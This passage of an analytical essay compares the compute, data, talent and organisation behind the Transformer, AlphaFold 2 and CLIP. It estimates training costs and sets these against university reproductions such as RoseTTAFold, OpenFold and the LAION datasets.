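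The Transformer set a record in English-to-German translation with less training compute than the best earlier system, a combination of several models. That system had scored 26.4 in BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, and the big Transformer model scored 28.4. Even the base model scored 27.3, using about one twenty-third of the earlier system's training compute by the paper's estimates.

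### What the two runs cost

| Measure | AlexNet, one network | Transformer, base | Transformer, big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 GTX 580s | 8 P100s | 8 P100s |
| Training time | 5–6 days | 12 hours | 3.5 days |
| GPU-days | 10–12 | 4 | 28 |
| FLOP if the chips ran near full speed | 1.5 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| FLOP from the operations needed | 4.6 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^19 |

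Vaswani and colleagues estimated the Transformer's training compute by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs, eight, and by 9.5 trillion operations a second for each GPU, which is close to the P100's maximum. The same method gives 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP for AlexNet, whose GPUs could each do 1.58 trillion operations a second.

Real runs are slower, so the last row is closer to the truth. AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion operations to classify an image and about three times as many to train on it. Over 1.2 million images and 90 passes, that comes to 4.6 × 10^17 operations. The usual rule for training a Transformer is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The big model has 213 million parameters, and each parameter was applied to about 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps, which gives 1.0 × 10^19 operations.

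By either method, the big Transformer took roughly 15 to 20 times as much compute as AlexNet but only about two and a half times as many GPU-days, because its chips were faster.

A well-funded university group could easily have paid for the Transformer run. The big model took 672 GPU-hours, which comes to about $2,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, a high estimate. At the same rate, the base model would have cost less than $300. Academics were already doing runs of this length. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) trained their translation models at Stanford for 7 to 10 days each on the same 4.5 million sentence pairs.

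### What the reported runs leave out

Finding a new design takes more than one training run, and this was true of AlexNet too. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. His two GPUs could have completed about 66 full training runs, or 3 × 10^19 FLOP, if they had run continuously for that year. The year of experiments therefore used at most about three times the compute of the big Transformer's final run, and the equipment would still have cost $1,000, plus electricity.

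Google used more compute on experiments than on the final training run. Vaswani and colleagues publish results for 18 variants of the base model. Each took about four GPU-days, or some 72 in total, which is more than twice the final run. The footnote on contributions credits Niki Parmar with testing "countless model variants", so the published ones were only a fraction of those tested.

The paper gives no total for the project's compute. If the final run took 9.6% of it, the share Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI's spending in 2024, the project used about 290 GPU-days, worth $21,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The true figure could be much higher. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie et al., March 2017) reported several hundred experiments at Google on the same English–German task. They used more than 250,000 GPU-hours, 372 times as many as the big Transformer's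 run. They would have taken three and a half years on one machine with eight GPUs and cost $750,000 at the same hourly rate. That was a separate project on older designs, but it shows how much compute Google would give to a single translation study.

A university could probably have found $21,000 for a promising idea, but is unlikely to have found $750,000. Whether the need for compute kept universities from finding the Transformer therefore depends on how much compute the experiments used, which the paper does not report.

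Researchers outside companies also experimented heavily. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the cost of developing language models as well as training them, and examined the logs of a project that won a best-paper award in 2018. *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) recounts that the main expense was tuning and other development work, rather than training any one model.

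Google also had software and engineers. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, the intern, spent much of the project building tensor2tensor, a library that replaced the team's earlier code. The footnote credits it with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research". Google later released the library, but a university group in early 2017 would have had to write its own.

In later accounts, members of the Transformer team give most of the credit to people and circumstances. Jakob Uszkoreit had been arguing for attention without recurrence since about 2014, though many colleagues doubted it. The team's early versions only matched the best recurrent networks. Then Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000, overheard a corridor conversation about the project, joined the team, and wrote his own version of the code, which performed much better. Uszkoreit has said that ideas like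 this need very careful implementation by a few experienced people before they work at all. Gomez remembers months of fast trial and error in which the team removed or replaced one component after another.

These are recollections of a famous success, and people tend to remember corridor conversations better than the computers they used. Still, the recollections support the talent explanation, because the same idea on the same machines performed much better once Shazeer had rewritten the code. They also support the explanation based on incentives and team organisation, because eight people worked on one system, their managers seldom asked for updates, and the paper lists them in random order as equal contributors. But fast trial and error also requires GPUs that are free when someone has an idea, so the accounts do not rule out compute as an explanation.

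### BERT and GPT-3

BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, is a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Developers can then adapt it to many language tasks. Google trained the smaller version, BERT-base, on 16 of its own TPU chips for four days. *Multi-node Bert-pretraining* (2020) describes a cheaper way to train BERT at the Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto. Training took 12 days on 256 low-budget GPUs, in a cluster worth about $600,000. If the hardware lasts three years, 12 days of its use is worth only about $6,600. The difficulty for a university was getting such a cluster.

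GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, was far beyond a university's budget. It has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2024). At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 30,000 times as much as the big Transformer. The eight P100s that trained the Transformer would have needed about 130 years at full speed. On the V100 chips that OpenAI used, running at 30% of their maximum speed, training would have taken 2.3 million GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that would have cost $3.5 million to $7 million, not counting any experiments.

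Many academics responded by studying models that companies had already trained. Google had released BERT's parameters for anyone to download, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

### Reproducing a result

Results take much less computing time to reproduce once somebody has shown that they are possible. A year after the Transformer paper, Ott, Edunov and colleagues matched its English–German accuracy in under five hours on eight GPUs (*Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, 2018). That took less than 40 GPU-hours, compared with 672 for the original. The reduction came from less precise arithmetic, larger batches of training data and newer chips.

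Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021), in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, set out to train a model as good as BERT-base in 24 hours on one server with eight older GPUs. They estimated the cost at $50 to $100 per run. On GLUE, a set of language tests, their model averaged 81.1 and BERT-base averaged 81.5. Their model handled only passages of up to 128 tokens, so it could not replace BERT for reading comprehension.

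They also estimated that Google's original code would take about six days to train BERT-base on their server and 26 days to train the larger version. At the same prices, that is roughly $300 to $600 for BERT-base and $1,300 to $2,600 for the larger version. Izsak and colleagues call training such models prohibitively expensive for academic groups, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite them for the claim that medium to large versions of BERT can cost too much for academic projects. These prices hardly support that claim for a single run, though a project with dozens of runs could be too expensive.

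Izsak and colleagues had to pay to search for good training settings. They considered 108 combinations, stopped the clear failures after three hours, and dropped half of the remaining runs after 12 hours. The search could have taken up to 81 days of server time, or about $4,000 to $8,000. Anyone who reuses the settings pays only for the last day of server time. When Izsak and colleagues used the same settings on French text without further tuning, the model scored 78.5% on a French test, against 79.1% for CamemBERT, an established French model.

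The recipe also relied on work done at companies, including Microsoft's training software and Facebook's improvements to BERT, and two of the three authors worked at Intel. A cheap reproduction may therefore be weak evidence of what universities could do alone.

The price of training a model like BERT has continued to fall. *MosaicBERT* began as a March 2023 blog post titled "MosaicBERT: Pretraining BERT from Scratch for $20". *NE-BERT* (2026), a similar model for nine languages of northeast India, took 17 hours to train on one GPU and cost $7.31, although matching BERT's scores was not the goal.

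GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has become cheap to train too. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for a week on 32 TPU chips. By January 2026, he could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with about three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. By March, further changes, including a better training dataset, had cut the time to two hours, or about $48 at the same hourly price.

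An open contest to train the smallest version of GPT-2 as fast as possible gives some idea of where such savings come from. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 by 36 contributors, who cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, or about 60 cents of GPU time at $3 per GPU-hour. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas that originated in the contest a further 1.6 times. Most of the saving therefore came from research that others had already done. METR also points out that the list of records omits failed attempts, so the 60 cents excludes nearly all the cost of reaching that time.

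### Finding an idea and exploiting it

In the early 2010s, a university group could both find an idea like AlexNet's and exploit it, because the next improvement needed a few more graphics cards, which any good department could buy. A university group could also have afforded the training run that proved the Transformer, which cost about $2,000, but not the run that made the most of it three years later, which cost millions. The Transformer's advantage also grows with scale, so the organisations with the most compute had the most to gain from it.

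Google developed the Transformer with public data and modest final training runs, so neither private data nor the size of those runs explains why a company did it first. The more likely explanations are Google's researchers, its freedom to put eight of them on one problem, and its compute for experiments. The researchers and that freedom seem to have mattered more than the compute, given how much the results improved when Shazeer joined. But this is one case, which people remember because it succeeded, and it cannot show how often university groups ran out of GPUs before they could get similar ideas to work.

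Compute does not fully explain who exploited the idea either. Google had invented the Transformer, made its own AI chips, and bought the company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had founded, but OpenAI, which was much smaller, built GPT-3. Uszkoreit has said that Google could have had a similar model in 2019 or 2020. Training GPT-3 took millions of dollars, but among the labs that could afford it, OpenAI did it first because it had decided to try.

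## AlphaFold 2: public data and a company team

Nobody knows how many university groups came close to inventing the Transformer, so protein structure prediction allows a better comparison between universities and companies. Dozens of university groups were working on it with the same public data, and a contest ranked their methods every two years. DeepMind entered the contest in 2018 and won. It won again in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, by such a wide margin that the organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

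### The problem and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape helps explain what the protein does. In a June 2025 talk, *AI is Revolutionizing Scientific Discovery*, John Jumper said that measuring one shape takes a year or two of work and about $100,000. Jumper led the AlphaFold team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Biologists know about 200,000 protein shapes but billions of amino acid sequences, so they would like a computer to work out the shape from the sequence.

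The best methods rely on evidence from evolution. Researchers line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and look for positions that change together. If a mutation at position 20 usually comes with one at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit without a matching change in the other. With enough such pairs, a model can infer much of the protein's shape.

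The contest, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), began in 1994. Its organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so entrants cannot tune their methods to the answers. Entrants are given the proteins' sequences and usually have three weeks to send in predictions. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that the targets are also harder than most newly solved proteins.

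The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and check one carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, then average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. Random predictions score about 20, and a score above 90 means even the small details are mostly right.

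### The results in 2018 and 2020

CASP ranks groups by the sum of their z-scores across targets. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average for its target. The 2018 totals below come from *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* and the 2020 totals from *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

| Measure | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's total z-score | 52.8 | 244.0 |
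| Total z-score of the runner-up, a university group | 36.6 (Yang Zhang) | 92.1 (David Baker) |
| Targets on which DeepMind did best | about a third | 88 of 97 |

DeepMind's score was 1.4 times the runner-up's in 2018 and 2.6 times in 2020. These ratios are more informative than the totals because the 2018 totals cover only the hardest targets, those without a known relative.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who competed in 2018 with his own model, wrote an essay about each contest. He judged in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) that the first AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. Zhang's group was not far behind on the easier targets. AlQuraishi did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s.

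*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) gives AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 CASP14 assessment as 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Both error figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure.

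### The training run and the data

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about a week, then fine-tuned it for about four more days. They don't report the compute in FLOP, but it can be estimated from the hardware and training time. Each chip has two cores and can perform at most 123 trillion operations a second, so 64 chips could have done at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations in 11 days. If the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed, training took about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about 220 times the training compute of the big Transformer, but less than 1% of GPT-3's.

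Jumper counts one core as roughly one GPU, which makes the run about 34,000 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, it would cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Few university departments had 128 such chips in 2020, but public supercomputing centres had far more. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 GPUs, and university researchers could apply for time on it. It could have supplied 34,000 GPU-hours in about an hour and a quarter. AlQuraishi called the training compute a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for this kind of problem. Jumper has since said it was within the scope of academic resources.

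But the contest entry needed more than one run. The team first trained a model on experimental structures and used it to predict the structures of about 356,000 other proteins. Then it trained five versions of the final network from scratch on a mixture of experimental and predicted structures. If all six models took as long as the reported run, the total was about 200,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000 to $600,000. That would have been a large grant for a university group, but it equals only about seven hours of computing on all of Summit.

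The experimental structures all came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which biologists have deposited their results for about 50 years. DeepMind helped build one new database of protein sequences from public sources, then released it, and several rival teams used it. When Jumper and colleagues removed this database, the average score fell by only 0.4 points. Removing both it and another public collection lowered the score by 6.1 points, so the sequences mattered, but rivals could use them too. The only training data that rivals lacked were the predicted structures, which DeepMind had made with compute.

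### One team with one goal

In the 2018 contest, dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them, lost to about ten people at DeepMind. AlQuraishi's explanation starts with how the academic groups were organised, and he blamed the loss partly on their secrecy. They hid their methods from one another until each contest was over, so they learned from each other's work only once every two years.

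AlQuraishi's best example concerns the two groups nearest to DeepMind. Jinbo Xu's group had worked out how to predict the distances between amino acids, which are more informative than contacts, meaning whether two amino acids touch. Zhang's group still predicted only contacts, but had much better software for turning predictions into a folded structure. AlQuraishi thought that a system combining the two might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. Neither group had the other's method, whereas DeepMind's researchers could presumably share their findings every day.

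University laboratories also had almost no well-paid software engineers. AlQuraishi attributed about half of the first AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to the engineering of its neural network. This was a well-informed guess by a competitor who had just seen the results.

After the 2020 contest, he credited the people on the team first and the organisation second. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties and stayed in the same job for years, whereas students and postdocs leave a university laboratory at about the time they become good at the work. Eighteen people shared first authorship of the AlphaFold 2 contest abstract. A PhD student needs a result that is recognisably their own, and being one of 18 first authors is poor evidence of that.

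The way AlphaFold 2 improved strengthens this argument. Jumper says it scored about 30 points higher than its predecessor and that many medium-sized ideas contributed. One of the most celebrated was equivariance, a design that makes the network treat a rotated protein as the same protein. Removing it lowered the score by two or three points. A student can publish a famous idea like that one, but somebody also has to develop the others, and a one-point improvement is hardly enough for a thesis.

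DeepMind could also accept worse results while it developed a new approach. *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper's (2024) Nobel lecture, describes how the team gave up its highly tuned system and tried to predict structures without evolutionary information. Around October 2018, the team combined this work with parts of the first AlphaFold, and the resulting system scored around two points below the published one. A university group would have struggled to publish that result, but DeepMind's team took it as a sign that the approach would work.

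Being a company was not enough. AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies than about universities. The drug companies had money, a commercial interest in proteins, and in some cases private collections of structures for particular protein families that rivalled the public archive, yet they had hardly worked on the problem. So the organisational explanation is about one laboratory that chose this goal and put a stable team on it.

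The effects of the team's organisation are hard to separate from those of its talent. Jumper's career comes close to a test, because it shows the same person working under different rules. He first studied proteins at a company with custom chips for simulating them. When he left for a PhD, he lost access to that hardware and turned to machine learning because he "didn't want to just do the same thing with less compute". His great success came only after he joined DeepMind. He presumably brought his talent with him, but he gained colleagues, computers and freedom from academic rules all at once, so his career cannot show which of them made the difference. It does suggest that a shortage of compute can push a good researcher towards better methods.

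### The compute used for experiments

As with the Transformer, though, a team can only try many ideas if it has the machines to test them. In his talk, Jumper warned his audience not to be distracted by the compute figure for the final model, because "the real cost of compute is the cost of ideas that didn't work". AlQuraishi wrote in 2018 that the team probably wouldn't have found its simple final method without searching so quickly, which took both people and computers. He also said that the compute needed to run equivariant networks had slowed his own work on them.

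Jumper and colleagues do not report how much compute the experiments took. If the final training was 9.6% of the total, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, the project used between 350,000 and 2.1 million GPU-hours, depending on whether the final training counts as one run or six. That much compute would be worth roughly $0.5 million to $6 million. OpenAI's share may be a poor guide to a protein project because the company builds language models, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

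Later work gives a better idea of how much compute each experiment might have needed. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, retrained AlphaFold 2's network and found that it reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours, or 3% of the training time. A university group with eight GPUs of the same kind would need about eight days for a trial of that length, while a group with 128 would need 12 hours. Over the two years between contests, the first group could run about 90 trials one after another and the second about 1,500.

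Ninety trials are enough to find one big idea but probably not dozens of small ones, especially because training runs vary by chance and a gain of one point may need several repeats to confirm. Progress through many small ideas therefore favors both a large team and a large budget for experiments, and the AlphaFold case cannot fully separate the two. Public supercomputers had enough capacity for these experiments, but a group that has to apply for time, wait for a decision and then share the machine cannot easily test a new idea the next day.

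The compute that AlphaFold 2 used to make its predictions mattered less. During the contest, DeepMind ran 5 to 40 GPUs for hours or days on each protein, which AlQuraishi found baffling. But Jumper and colleagues later found that skipping a step that averaged over repeated runs made the network eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

### How university groups followed

DeepMind's talk at the 2020 contest only outlined AlphaFold 2's method. Baker's group at the University of Washington started from that outline and built RoseTTAFold, which it published in July 2021 on the same day as the AlphaFold 2 paper. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) reports that on the 2020 targets, RoseTTAFold clearly beat the best university entries, including the group's own, and came close to matching AlphaFold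 2.

The RoseTTAFold team had much less hardware than DeepMind. Their GPUs did not have enough memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces totaling 260 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 also trained on pieces, of 256 amino acids at first and 384 during fine-tuning. For a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on an RTX 2080, a gaming graphics card, after an hour and a half of database searches. Baek and colleagues suggest that hardware limits might explain the remaining gap with AlphaFold 2, though they also mention differences in design and DeepMind's heavier use of compute for each prediction. The explanation based on compute per prediction now looks unlikely, since DeepMind found that it could do without most of that compute.

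This fast recovery is hard to explain if access to hardware had been the main obstacle. Baker's group closed much of the gap in about seven months, after it learned roughly which ideas worked. However, DeepMind had found those ideas by experiment. Baker's group did not have to run many of the failed experiments itself, and neither did the people who reproduced BERT cheaply.

OpenFold went further and copied AlphaFold 2's design exactly. DeepMind had released the finished model but not its training code, so AlQuraishi and his collaborators wrote their own. They trained on 44 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 47 days of uninterrupted training, which would cost $75,000 to $150,000. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the training data, reports that on 90 protein domains from the 2022 contest, OpenFold's mean score was 73.8 and AlphaFold 2's was 74.6. The difference is well within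 the margin of error.

| System | Led by | Reported training compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | DeepMind | 128 TPU v3 cores for 11 days per model | Median of 92.4 on the 2020 targets |
| OpenFold (paper in 2024) | Universities | 44 A100s, about 50,000 GPU-hours | Mean of 73.8 on 90 domains from 2022, against 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 |

OpenFold was trained on about as many examples as AlphaFold 2, so it needed about as many operations. Yet 50,000 A100-hours at full speed come to 5.6 × 10^22 operations, over seven times the capacity that DeepMind used. The university-led team apparently used a much smaller share of its chips' capacity. The hardware may explain some of the difference, but Ahdritz and colleagues also describe a long struggle with software that wasted memory, which fits AlQuraishi's complaint about a lack of engineers.

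Compute also constrained OpenFold. The team used AlphaFold 2's own parameters to generate the predicted structures for training, because training a first model for that purpose would have taken too much compute. During the main run, a bug removed some of the network's input. The team found the bug but did not have enough compute to start again. Its compute came from the Flatiron Institute, two public supercomputing centres, the volunteer group OpenBioML, and two companies, Stability AI and Nvidia. Several authors worked at Nvidia.

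Ahdritz and colleagues also trained the network on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the data. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the first AlphaFold in 2018. Jumper concludes that his team's research was worth a hundredfold increase in data, but the comparison is inexact because the two systems were tested on different proteins. OpenFold's test proteins came from a continuous evaluation whose targets are often too easy, as AlQuraishi complained in 2018. Even so, the experiment shows that better design can replace a lot of data.

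### AlphaFold 3 and Boltz

In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website. DeepMind released the code that November, but gave the trained parameters only to academics who applied for them.

A team at MIT released Boltz-1 in the same month. It was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, and anyone, including drug companies, could use it. Boltz-2 followed in June 2025 and can also estimate how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. The MIT team developed it with Recursion, a drug discovery company, and trained it on Recursion's supercomputer, which has 504 H100 GPUs. Harvard's Kempner Institute plans to have more than twice as many, but very few universities have a comparable machine. Leaders of the Boltz team have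 since founded a company of the same name.

University researchers could therefore match a leading company's model within about six months of reading how it worked, but they used a company's chips to build the next version. Models of this kind need a lot of compute for their size. Supercomputing System AI Lab's *MegaFold* reports that a training step for AlphaFold 3 takes about ten times as long as one for a language model of equal size.

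By 2026, universities and companies were both still working on problems AlphaFold had left unsolved, such as predicting the structures of proteins that switch between different shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a January 2026 article, describes how the academics Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2's network to predict alternative shapes. The retrained network got 57% of them right but consistently failed on proteins that refold completely. Apple has released a structure prediction model with a simpler design that does not need the sequences of related proteins.

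### Why language models may be different

AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence that DeepMind's success did not come from private data, and fairly strong evidence that it did not come from the size of the final training run. Compute for experiments, talent and organisation all remain plausible explanations. AlphaFold 2 supports organisation more than the Transformer did, because so many capable academics were working on the same problem in separate groups. But that conclusion may hold only for scientific models of moderate size.

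AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, and GPT-3 has almost 1,900 times as many. The AlphaFold team compensated for scarce data by building knowledge about proteins into the network. In an interview for Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper described AlphaFold as a custom system, unlike general foundation models. Developers of language models had far more text to train on and could improve their models by making them larger, so their final runs soon cost millions of dollars, which a university department could not have covered by organising itself better.

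But nobody has shown that protein models must stay small. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models, which learn from sequences alone, use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. Ahdritz and colleagues think a larger version of AlphaFold 2's network might be worth building.

Protein structure prediction also had an unusually clear goal. The contest set a target for every team, and teams could use the structure archive to check their progress between contests. AlQuraishi thinks DeepMind's way of working is very good for answering questions but not for asking them, and that in most of biology the interesting part is finding the question. The developers of early language models had no such contest to define which abilities to aim for.

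University groups caught up quickly because DeepMind published its methods in detail and released a working model to check their own against. The companies with the largest language models now publish much less, so a university trying to catch up with them would have to repeat more of the failed experiments itself.

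## Private and public image-text data: CLIP and LAION

AlexNet, the Transformer and AlphaFold 2 all learned from public data, so they provide little evidence of how much private data matters. CLIP, an image recognition model that OpenAI trained in 2021 on a dataset it never released, provides better evidence. Within months, volunteers published a dataset of the same size, so academics could find out whether data was the only thing they had lacked.

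### How CLIP works

CLIP learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the web, so nobody has to label the images by hand. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each caption. Training brings the lists for a matching image and caption closer together and pushes the lists for mismatched pairs apart. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes batches of 32,768 pairs, in which the model has to find the right pairings among more than a billion possible ones.

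For an image i, the model gives caption j the probability

p(j | i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. τ is a small positive number adjusted during training. Suppose a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 with "my dog at the beach", 0.2 with "a grey cat" and 0.1 with "used car for sale". With τ at its starting value of 0.07, the three captions get probabilities of about 77%, 18% and 4%. Training raises the probability of the right caption for each image, and of the right image for each caption.

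Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories without any labelled examples. It compares an image with phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a crane" and picks the closest match. On ImageNet, its first guess was right for 76.2% of images, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier system of this kind. Its top five guesses included the right label 95% of the time, compared with about 85% for AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels.

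OpenAI's CLIP is a simplified version of ConVIRT, which researchers at Stanford University had developed for medical images. Radford and colleagues write that ConVIRT and similar projects had trained for days on 100,000 to 200,000 images. The largest public alternative, YFCC100M, had 100 million photos, but only 15 million remained after OpenAI removed those without a usable English title or description. OpenAI therefore built its own dataset of 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most attempts to reproduce CLIP use other data because OpenAI never released this dataset.

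But OpenAI collected CLIP's image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. Unlike Meta, which owns WhatsApp, it did not have billions of users to collect data from in 2021. The dataset was private only because OpenAI had collected it and did not release it.

### Google's JFT-300M

Google's private dataset JFT-300M, which outsiders could not easily copy, contains 303 million images in about 18,000 categories. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) used it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* for the first Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. Jakob Uszkoreit, from the original Transformer team, was a co-author.

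One version of the model, after final training on ImageNet, scored 87.76% when first trained on Google's private JFT-300M dataset and 85.30% when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a public collection of 14 million images. The JFT-300M run also used about three times as much compute, so the private data explains at most part of the 2.5-point difference. Google's data mattered more for larger models, which showed their full advantage only with JFT-300M. Still, anyone could have trained the public-data version in about 30 days on a standard cloud machine with eight TPU cores.

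### How volunteers built LAION

In the spring of 2021, Christoph Schuhmann wrote some rough code for collecting image-text pairs and asked for help on the chat platform Discord. He taught physics and computer science at a school in Germany, according to Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher’s Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023). The volunteers who joined became LAION, a non-profit.

The volunteers who built LAION-400M started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the description that a browser can show when an image fails to load. They discarded tiny images and very short texts, then used CLIP to measure how well each remaining image matched its text. They could do this because OpenAI had released the trained model, although it had kept the training data private. They dropped every pair with a similarity below 0.3, which left 413 million.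 Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) declared in *LAION-400M* that the gap to private datasets was closed.

A larger dataset followed in 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) describes how the same method reduced about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. Google's private datasets for its ALIGN and BASIC models had 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion pairs. The LAION team downloaded the data on about 300 small rented machines with 1 GB of memory each, and *LAION Roars* puts the cost of assembling the dataset at roughly $10,000.

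Any university department could have found $10,000, so lack of money does not explain why academics had not built such a dataset before. Incentives may explain it better, since collecting web links for months is poor material for a thesis. By 2021, CLIP had also shown that such a dataset was worth having and given the volunteers a cheap way to filter one. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that DataComp, a later open dataset, also uses OpenAI's model for filtering. The open datasets therefore partly reflect what CLIP learned from OpenAI's private data.

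### Matching CLIP with public data

Researchers from LAION, several universities and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany then trained their own versions of CLIP with OpenCLIP, a free software package. The table gives the models' accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled examples. The last column comes from *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* by Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022). They trained on the English part of LAION-5B for 2.7 times as long as OpenAI had, measured by the number of examples processed.

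| Model size | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-5B (English), longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 (smallest) | 63.3% | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| B/16 | 68.3% | 67.0% | 70.2% |
| L/14 | 75.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| H/14 (largest) | not trained | not trained | 78.0% |

When trained on the same number of image-text pairs, the public LAION version nearly matched the smallest CLIP model but scored 2.8 points lower at the L/14 size. Training longer on almost six times as many pairs closed most of that gap.

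Cherti and colleagues also varied the data and the length of training separately, which none of the earlier cases allowed. These are their results for L/14. Each showing of an image-text pair to the model counts as one example, and the model sees most pairs many times.

| Pairs in the dataset | 13 billion examples | 34 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 64.0% | 64.8% |
| 400 million | 73.1% | 73.9% |
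| 2.3 billion | 73.1% | 75.2% |

With 80 million pairs, 2.6 times as much compute raised accuracy by less than a point, while five times as much data raised it by nine points. A university with a supercomputer but only the public data available in 2020 would almost certainly have failed to match CLIP, however long it trained. Above 400 million pairs, more data made no difference until the researchers also trained for longer. Data and compute were complements here, and which one limited a group depended on how much it had of each. The smallest differences in the table may be chance, because two identical runs of a smaller model differed by 0.4 points.

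### Who provided the compute

OpenAI trained its L/14 model on 256 V100 GPUs for 12 days, or about 74,000 GPU-hours. The L/14 run that matched it took about 123,000 GPU-hours on faster A100 chips, and the H/14 run took 230,000. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the H/14 run would have cost $345,000 to $690,000. A group with eight GPUs would have needed more than three years to complete it. All 29 runs in the study took 1.06 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million at the same rates.

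Most of this compute came from JUWELS Booster, a public supercomputer at Jülich with 3,744 A100s, and some from the company Stability AI. In an interview quoted in CTPwiki's *LAION*, a member of LAION said the organization relied mostly on cloud compute rather than money, including idle GPUs in Stability AI's cluster.

So to match the best CLIP model, the academics needed both public data and far more compute than an ordinary department had. They could have matched the smallest model on their own, since the run on LAION-400M took about 8,900 GPU-hours, or 46 days on eight A100s. The H/14 run would take little more than a week on the Kempner Institute's planned 1,144 GPUs.

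A lack of talent does not seem to have been the obstacle. But this was a reproduction of CLIP, similar to RoseTTAFold and the cheaply trained versions of BERT, and Cherti and colleagues closely followed OpenAI's training recipe.

### The companies' next models

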